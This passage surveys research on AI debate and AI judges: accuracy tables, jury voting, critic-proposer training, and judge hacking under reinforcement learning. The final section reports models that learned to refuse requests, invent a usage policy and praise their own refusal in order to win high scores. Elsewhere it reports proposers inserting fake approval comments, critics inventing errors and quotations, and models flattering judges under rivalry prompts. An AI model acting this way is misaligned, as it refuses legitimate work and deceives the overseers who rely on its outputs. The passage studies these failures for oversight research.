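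### AI judges of the same debaters

Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The models in this table had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| **GPT-4o** | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 85.3% | 78.9% |
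| **Gemma-3-4B** | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant, though the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was close (p = 0.068). With the same debaters, debate helped one judge and made another do no better than chance.

One explanation is that the larger models already knew most of the facts, so they had little to learn from the debates. All five models were more accurate after the debate than the human participants, although the humans improved more. The researchers also suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, which would fit the results for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma. This fits less well with the human results, since people knew less about these topics than most of the models and still benefited. The researchers call this explanation tentative because they didn't directly vary the gap in ability between judge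 and debaters.

In other runs, the AI judges were told to hold either the correct or the mistaken general belief. When the judges were assigned the mistaken belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the judges were told both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave good reasons. The difference may partly reflect how each model resolved that conflict rather than how easily it can be persuaded.

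A judge's verdict can also depend on things unrelated to the arguments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found that their AI judge favoured the second speaker when that speaker could reply to each statement before the round ended. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between debates of that kind and debates in which both sides spoke at once. But their judges often favoured whichever answer came first or whichever came second, and did so more in debates than in other formats.

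### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues tested juries of people by combining individual verdicts from three of their conditions afterwards into 72 groups of three. By majority vote, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. If the weights are the confidence scores themselves, one person with a score of 90 outvotes two people with scores of 40.

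Both comparisons are of votes before and after the debate, so most of the roughly 19-point gain comes from the debate rather than from voting. After the debate, individuals were right 54% to 63% of the time in the three conditions that supplied the verdicts.

Weighting verdicts by confidence can help because confident people were more often right. In the debate and human discussion conditions combined, 61% of verdicts after the debate were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75. Confidence would be a worse guide after consultancy, which made people more confident without making them more accurate.

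Voting didn't produce a significant gain among AI judges. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some told to hold the correct general belief and some the mistaken one, the accuracy of weighted voting rose from 52.5% before the debate to 55.3% after it. Panels of seven copies were not significantly better.

Discussion could make the copies less accurate. When three of them had to agree on a verdict, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When they didn't have to agree, outnumbered copies that had been told the truth gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered copies with the mistaken belief corrected themselves only 17.7% of the time.

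Panels of seven drawn from five different models did improve with discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Their members also had different invented backgrounds, so either kind of variety could be responsible. Among people, three to ten minutes of discussion made almost no difference (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

### When a critic helps

Debaters in these studies mostly had to defend the answer they were assigned. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), they choose their own positions. A proposer solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. It sees the problem and the solution, so it has all the information the debaters have. Both debaters can win if they agree, so the game is not zero-sum.

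If most solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything looks accurate. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which averages a score for identifying correct solutions and a score for identifying incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that always approves is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41%.

The table shows how much debate improved macro-F1 over consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of cases it judged correctly.

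| Debaters and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B** | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash** | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5** | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| **gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B** | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| **Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B** | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. These two problems always occurred together, so it's unclear from five pairings which one matters more. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. The larger Qwen pairing gained 14 points with the original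 prompt but 7.3 points with a simpler one.

A second consultant didn't close the gap on the programming problems, so the critic was contributing more than extra text. But nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the pairings where debate helped, removing the later replies left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Kenton and colleagues had also found that three rounds were no better than one.

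Where debate helped, the judge's final macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. A judge that follows its critic this closely depends on the critic being honest. The critics in this experiment could agree with a correct solution and had no reward for misleading anyone, so the experiment didn't test how judges would respond to a critic with an incentive to deceive them.

### Prompts that stress rivalry

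In a debate without training, only the prompt makes the players opponents. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond when the prompt stresses rivalry. Four language models worked on the same task over several rounds and could read one another's answers. In the rivalry version, the prompt described the discussion as a zero-sum game with one winner and warned that losers would be removed from the platform. In some runs, a fair judge also commented on the quality of the answers after each round.

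Another model scored the answers for puffery (inflated claims about one's own work), inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery. The table shows the combined score for these behaviours and measures of answer quality.

| | No rivalry | Rivalry | Rivalry and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Persuasive essays: competitive behaviour** | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| **Persuasive essays: factual accuracy** | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
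| **Search questions: competitive behaviour** | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| **Search questions: correct answers** | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Puffery was the most common of these behaviours under rivalry. The effect was much larger for essays, which have no single right answer, than for search questions. The fair judge reduced competitive behaviour on both tasks, but it also halved the share of correct answers to the search questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that its comments may have discouraged the speculative guesses that are needed for hard searches. When the judge favoured particular models regardless of their answers, the models flattered it more.

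The prompt introduced a single winner and a threat of removal at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The experiment also had four players, none of whom received a reward for winning. The results show how models behave when told they are rivals. Training with opposed rewards could have a different effect, because players would keep using puffery only if it helped them win.

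### Debaters that have not learned from the judge

A prompted debater may argue for a false answer much less effectively than a trained one would. Kenton and colleagues point out that their models' earlier training had encouraged honesty, and that the theoretical guarantees of debate apply only to debaters trained to an equilibrium. Human debaters may also miss the best strategies, even when they try hard to win. Michael and colleagues warn that their debaters may not have discovered some effective dishonest strategies. KataGo's weakness to ring attacks was similarly hard to see until researchers trained an opponent to beat it.

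Khan and colleagues came closer to optimising debaters against a judge. In their strongest setting, the debater wrote 16 versions of each statement, and a model that hadn't read the story picked the most persuasive. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. This is encouraging for debate, but choosing among 16 versions can only find arguments that the model already writes fairly often. If one in 10,000 of the model's arguments were false but always fooled the judge, a batch of 16 would contain such an argument only about 0.16% of the time. Training could make these arguments common, because each win would make the model more likely to use them again.

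Debaters can also adapt to what they are told about a judge. In the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, models read a description of the judge and then chose which side of a moral question to defend. They tended to choose the side the description suggested the judge would like, even when they had earlier given the opposite answer. But the judge was actually a model instructed to be objective, and the debaters persuaded it more often when they defended their own earlier answers. These debaters had to guess from the description what would persuade the judge, whereas trained debaters can learn this from thousands of verdicts.

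## Training debaters against a frozen judge

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. When a judge's verdicts set the reward, the judge is usually frozen, so the players learn to exploit its mistakes while it doesn't learn to correct them.

### One player and one judge

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports an experiment in training without an opponent. Qwen3-4B had to answer grade-school mathematics problems without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. The same model then judged its answers without seeing the correct ones, and training favoured the answers it accepted over those it rejected. After two rounds, the share of test answers the judge accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct had stayed at about 20%.

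Before training, the judge accepted 96% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones. With 21% of answers correct, the overall acceptance rate was 0.21 × 0.96 + 0.79 × 0.65, or about 72%. To raise that to 94% without giving more correct answers, the model had to get the judge to accept over 90% of the wrong ones. A frozen copy of the original model also accepted far more of the new wrong answers than of the old ones, so the judge hadn't simply become more lenient.

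The gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that is usually right has little room for this kind of hacking. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy on a related test was 84% and the gap was only 9 percentage points. Training on the judge's verdicts caused the gap to grow, since rewarding correct answers instead raised accuracy by 3 points and left the gap almost unchanged.

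Other judges made the same mistakes. A larger model from the same family accepted 77% of the wrong answers. A panel of models from three different companies accepted 55%, even though all three had to agree. Training against the panel's verdicts raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%.

Telling the judge to solve the problem again and reject anything doubtful didn't help much, as it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, even though the model's answer was visible the whole time. If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the one it is checking, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so that should happen at most 7% of the time.

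A stricter version, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, also worked as a training reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, though the model's accuracy hardly changed. This fix depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. On programming tasks, answering first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one easier to fool, because its own solutions were mostly wrong. The fix is therefore least useful for the questions debate is meant for, which the judge can't answer alone.

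The quality of the judge also affects how far the hacking goes. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models against several frozen judges. The table shows results for the larger model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, after 150 training steps.

| Source of reward | Answers the judge accepted | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B** | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
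| **Llama-3.2-3B** | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| **Known correct answers** | n/a | 61% → 65% |

The best judge kept results from getting worse but didn't improve them. One wrong answer it accepted had no errors until the final line, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

Kenton and colleagues wrote that judge hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. Wang tested whether this gap in ability determines how quickly hacking happens, and found two comparisons that suggested the opposite. In one, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner. The judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones better predicted how far the hacking went. But 12 pairings of judge and model are too few to separate the two explanations, and the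 judge was smaller than the model in only one of them.

### Adding an opponent

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters to win can make a judge more accurate. The debaters were copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the judge was a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo. As in Michael and colleagues' experiment, the debaters argued for assigned answers to questions about stories that the judge couldn't see. The Llama model wrote pairs of speeches for the same side, and training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in that side.

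The judge was right 4 percentage points more often after the debaters were trained. Training consultants to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve its accuracy in this way. However, the judge did nearly as well as in a debate when it could read opposing speeches from two consultants side by side. Much of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from presenting both sides, not from the rebuttals.

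These debaters had to defend the answers they were given, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers itself. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this with mathematics problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition. A proposer wrote a solution and a critic argued against it. Both were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different prompts. The frozen judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that solved 67% of the test problems on its own. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below 67% and soon passed it.

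The judge decided whether the proposer's final answer was correct. The proposer's reward, *r*, was its share of the judge's votes, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. Kenton and colleagues compared this with training the proposer on the judge's votes alone and with training it on the known answers.

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Judge alone** | 72.6% |
| **Judge and critic** | 74.7% |
| **Known answers** | 77.3% |

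The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods (2.1 of 4.7 points). These figures combine four runs with a critic and three without, but include only one run with known answers. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak. They acknowledge that this figure is too confident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

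After the peak, accuracy fell with the judge alone even as the reward kept rising, but with a critic accuracy stayed near its highest level. This difference matters more because designers can't tell when accuracy peaks on questions without known answers, so they can't just stop training then.

Kenton and colleagues tracked judge hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts are always right and 0 if they have no relation to correctness. Like macro-F1, it reveals when a judge looks accurate only because it accepts almost everything. The coefficient declined steadily with the judge alone but stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

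Slower training may explain part of this stability. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the proposer. These changes could delay judge hacking even if the critic did nothing.

Two simpler fixes that didn't use a critic did worse than the judge alone. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the proposer learned to hack the judge faster. When the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell more quickly.

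### What the proposer learned without a critic

When trained with the judge alone, the proposer learned to add comments implying that the judge or an opponent had already approved its solutions. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The proposer reasoned that any combination of letters 1 to 7 might be left, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 would always come next.

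But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after any number of the remaining letters have been typed. If *k* of the first seven letters are left, there are *k* + 2 possibilities, and summing over all 128 combinations gives 704. The judge accepted 128 as the answer. The proposer's solution included the comments "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win", although Bob, the prompt's name for the critic, took no part in this version of the training.

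A trick like this works on almost any question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is why hacking carried over so easily to new problems, especially when they trained on only a fifth of the data.

### What the critic learned

One version of the critic's prompt called it an "Honest Broker", with a primary duty to the truth, and told it to confirm correct solutions. Another told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same with either prompt.

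The reward explains this. Suppose the judge accepts a correct solution 95% of the time when the critic confirms it and 85% of the time when the critic complains that the question is ambiguous. The critic gets 0.05 on average for confirming and 0.15 for complaining, so training favours complaining, whatever the prompt asks for.

Some of the criticism was sound. In one debate, the proposer calculated a minimum for an expression by assuming that a cubic equation had three positive roots. The critic pointed out that the equation had only one real root at the proposer's chosen value, so the expression could not reach that minimum, and the judge ruled against the proposer. At other times, the critic asked whether the numbers in a question were real or complex. It also used bold text and capitals to insist that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

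Kenton and colleagues don't regard a dishonest critic as a failure in itself, because after training they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. But they regard the capitals and exaggeration as judge hacking.

The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before choosing how to attack it, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack. In early trials without a word limit, the critic dominated and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Accuracy was similar and stable with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless designers restrict the players.

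They also checked whether the critic could have helped more. They froze the proposer and first rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, which it learned to do reasonably well. They then rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The critic could recognise more mistakes than it could convince the judge of, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or because the judge rarely changed its verdict.

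This may have been harder because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. Even after spotting a real flaw, the judge might have had to solve the whole problem itself.

### A weaker judge and misleading prompts

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. It could now rarely solve a problem alone. Its verdicts worsened most with no critic, less with a critic, and least when the proposer could also reply to the critic. With the reply, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and a critic. The reply had not helped when the judge was stronger.

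The debates became less honest. The critic often invented quotations or claimed that the proposer had misread the question. The proposer replied with accusations and capital letters. Even so, when the judge saw the reply, it focused more on the mathematics and gave better verdicts.

In another test, the prompt told the proposer to give a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first it did, sometimes revealing that it was supposed to be wrong. Training then raised its accuracy to about the same peak as with the ordinary prompt, with or without a critic. The reward still came from a judge meant to accept correct answers, and solving the problem was apparently an easier way to earn it than hiding a mistake.

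When prompted to lead the weakened judge to the wrong conclusion, the critic invented arithmetic errors. Training didn't correct this, because the judge believed many of the invented errors and the critic earned reward for them. Training did remove the proposer's prompted dishonesty, because it lowered the proposer's reward.

A prompt is also easier to overcome than a lasting aim. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might behave differently, but Kenton and colleagues left testing this for later work.

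### Better answers under a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. The proposer became more accurate in that experiment too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, so the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

Both can happen at once because a proposer learns from differences in reward. Training programs commonly compare several solutions to the same problem and make those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose half the solutions to a problem are correct, and the critic becomes much more persuasive during training:

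| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct solutions accepted** | 90% | 20% |
| **Wrong solutions accepted** | 40% | 5% |
| **Judge's accuracy** | 75% | 57.5% |
| **Proposer's average reward** | 0.65 | 0.125 |
| **Reward for a correct solution, compared with the average** | +0.25 | +0.075 |

Late in training, the judge rejects 80% of correct solutions and is not much better than chance. But a correct solution still gets a higher reward on average than a wrong one, so training continues to favour it. The training signal is weaker, though some methods partly compensate by dividing it by the spread of the rewards.

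If the critic won every debate, correct and wrong solutions would both earn 0, and the proposer would learn nothing. This may be why accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's trials without a word limit. A judge that accepts everything causes the same problem, since correct and wrong solutions again earn the same reward. In the self-play experiment with Qwen3-4B, the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers shrank from 31 percentage points to 6.

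Both debate experiments show that the proposer can improve while the critic learns to mislead, but their results differ on whether debate protects the judge. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the models' starting points. Wells and colleagues used an easier dataset, and their model could already solve most of the problems. They also limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was because of its high starting accuracy. Kenton and colleagues' own model had more to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions.

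DeepMind's tight word limits probably mattered too, since its critics also came to dominate without them. No experiment has varied these features one at a time. Carro and colleagues still describe preventing debaters from exploiting the judge as an open challenge.

### Selecting arguments instead of training

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated it with best-of-N, which takes less. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. After reading the arguments, a weaker model estimated how likely each solution was to be correct. To imitate a trained critic, the researchers drew 10 critiques at random and kept the one that most lowered this estimate. To imitate a trained proposer, they drew several solutions and kept the one with the highest estimate after criticism.

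They could calculate the effect of stronger selection without writing new texts. If we rank *N* texts from worst to best and draw *n* of them with replacement, the probability that the best one drawn has rank *k* is

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

The first term is the probability that every draw has rank *k* or lower, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below *k*. With 50 texts and 10 draws, the best text wins about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

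The main test used 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs that Sonnet usually got wrong. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's estimate alone lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the decline and reduced judge hacking on the proofs. Rebuttals raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

On the first two kinds of task, debate helped more than giving the proposer an equally long time to think, so the gains didn't come from the extra text alone. On the proofs, extra thinking helped more than debate.

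Selecting the best of ten critiques instead of using an ordinary one made almost no difference to accuracy overall. The test could have missed a small effect, and the results varied by question. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critiques helped because they included a worked-out case in which the program failed. On another, even the strongest critique included no such case, and selection lowered accuracy.

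One program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. The true average is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first neighbour and an average of four more to reach the other. One critique also calculated 6, so it found no error there, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. The winning critique correctly rejected the formula but wrongly calculated the average as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to 0.

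A follow-up analysis, posted in the comments on the study, examined why having more critiques helped. Averaging the judge's estimates over several ordinary critiques helped a lot and accounted for most of the gain, because it made the judge less noisy. Picking the most damaging critique, which amounts to using a stronger opponent, added little except on programming problems with rebuttals.

### Whether the critic has to learn

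Kenton and colleagues concluded, by contrast, that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. In their preliminary runs, training the proposer against a frozen critic worked no better than using the judge alone, and sometimes worse. Allowing draws was no more successful. Their conclusion fits the results from GANs and distillation, where models learned to exploit frozen discriminators.

Reinforcement learning lets the proposer adapt more than best-of-N does. Best-of-N only selects among solutions that the model already writes. Reinforcement learning can develop a habit that works on every question, such as announcing the judge's approval, and a frozen critic can't learn to respond to it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect such habits. A frozen critic may therefore be enough when selection is mild but fail under long training.

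The evidence for that explanation is incomplete. Kenton and colleagues give no figures for their frozen critics, which were separate models and may have been better or worse at criticism than the trained one. A direct test would be to train two proposers for the same length of time, one against a learning critic and one against a frozen copy of the same critic.

Kenton and colleagues checked how long each player kept improving by having versions from nearby points in training play one another. Win rates alone can't show this, because two players that improve together may keep winning equally often. The critic seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and the proposer after about 40%, with no clear sign of the cycles that can occur in self-play. Much of the stability in accuracy therefore came after the critic had apparently stopped improving, though the critic may still have been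 adjusting to the proposer without getting stronger overall.

### When neither player learns

Training can also fail before the players discover any good or bad strategies. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on prover-estimator debate, in which one player breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The models debated questions about long stories, and more capable models checked the claims at the end of each debate.

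The estimator learned by reducing the squared difference between its probabilities and the results of these checks. The prover earned reward for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers, so the two objectives were not exactly opposed.

After up to 100 rounds of training, the one-billion-parameter prover had hardly changed from the original model, and its average reward was mostly negative. The estimator's errors fluctuated with no clear improvement. In a sample debate from a larger model, the estimates all stayed near 0.5, and the smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The eight-billion-parameter model took four days to train for 120 rounds and showed no clear progress.

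Guan and Hou conclude that gradient training may be unable to find a game's equilibrium even when the game has the right incentives. They describe the failure as structural and not just a matter of scale, but they also list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely causes. The prover barely changed, so the experiment gives little evidence about what a prover that did learn would do. Guan and Hou don't think the result refutes the theory. They suggest making the checks reliable and training the estimator separately before letting the two players adapt to each other.

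### Tasks without known answers

All these debate experiments used tasks with answers that researchers could check. Debate is more useful for tasks whose answers they can't check, such as open-ended research or judging the quality of writing. For these, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with a small judge and measuring progress with a more powerful one that isn't used in training.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a weakness in this kind of measurement. They trained small judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models to get high scores from the small judges. The models learned to exploit judges that scored without reasoning first, and lower scores from gpt-oss-120b revealed this. But gpt-oss-120b gave very high scores to the models trained with judges that reasoned before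 scoring.

Those models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add an assessment praising the refusal. This deceived gpt-oss-120b as well as the small judges. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a separate creative-writing test, where an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. This training had only one player. A critic with the opposite reward would have had a reason to point out that the policy was invented.
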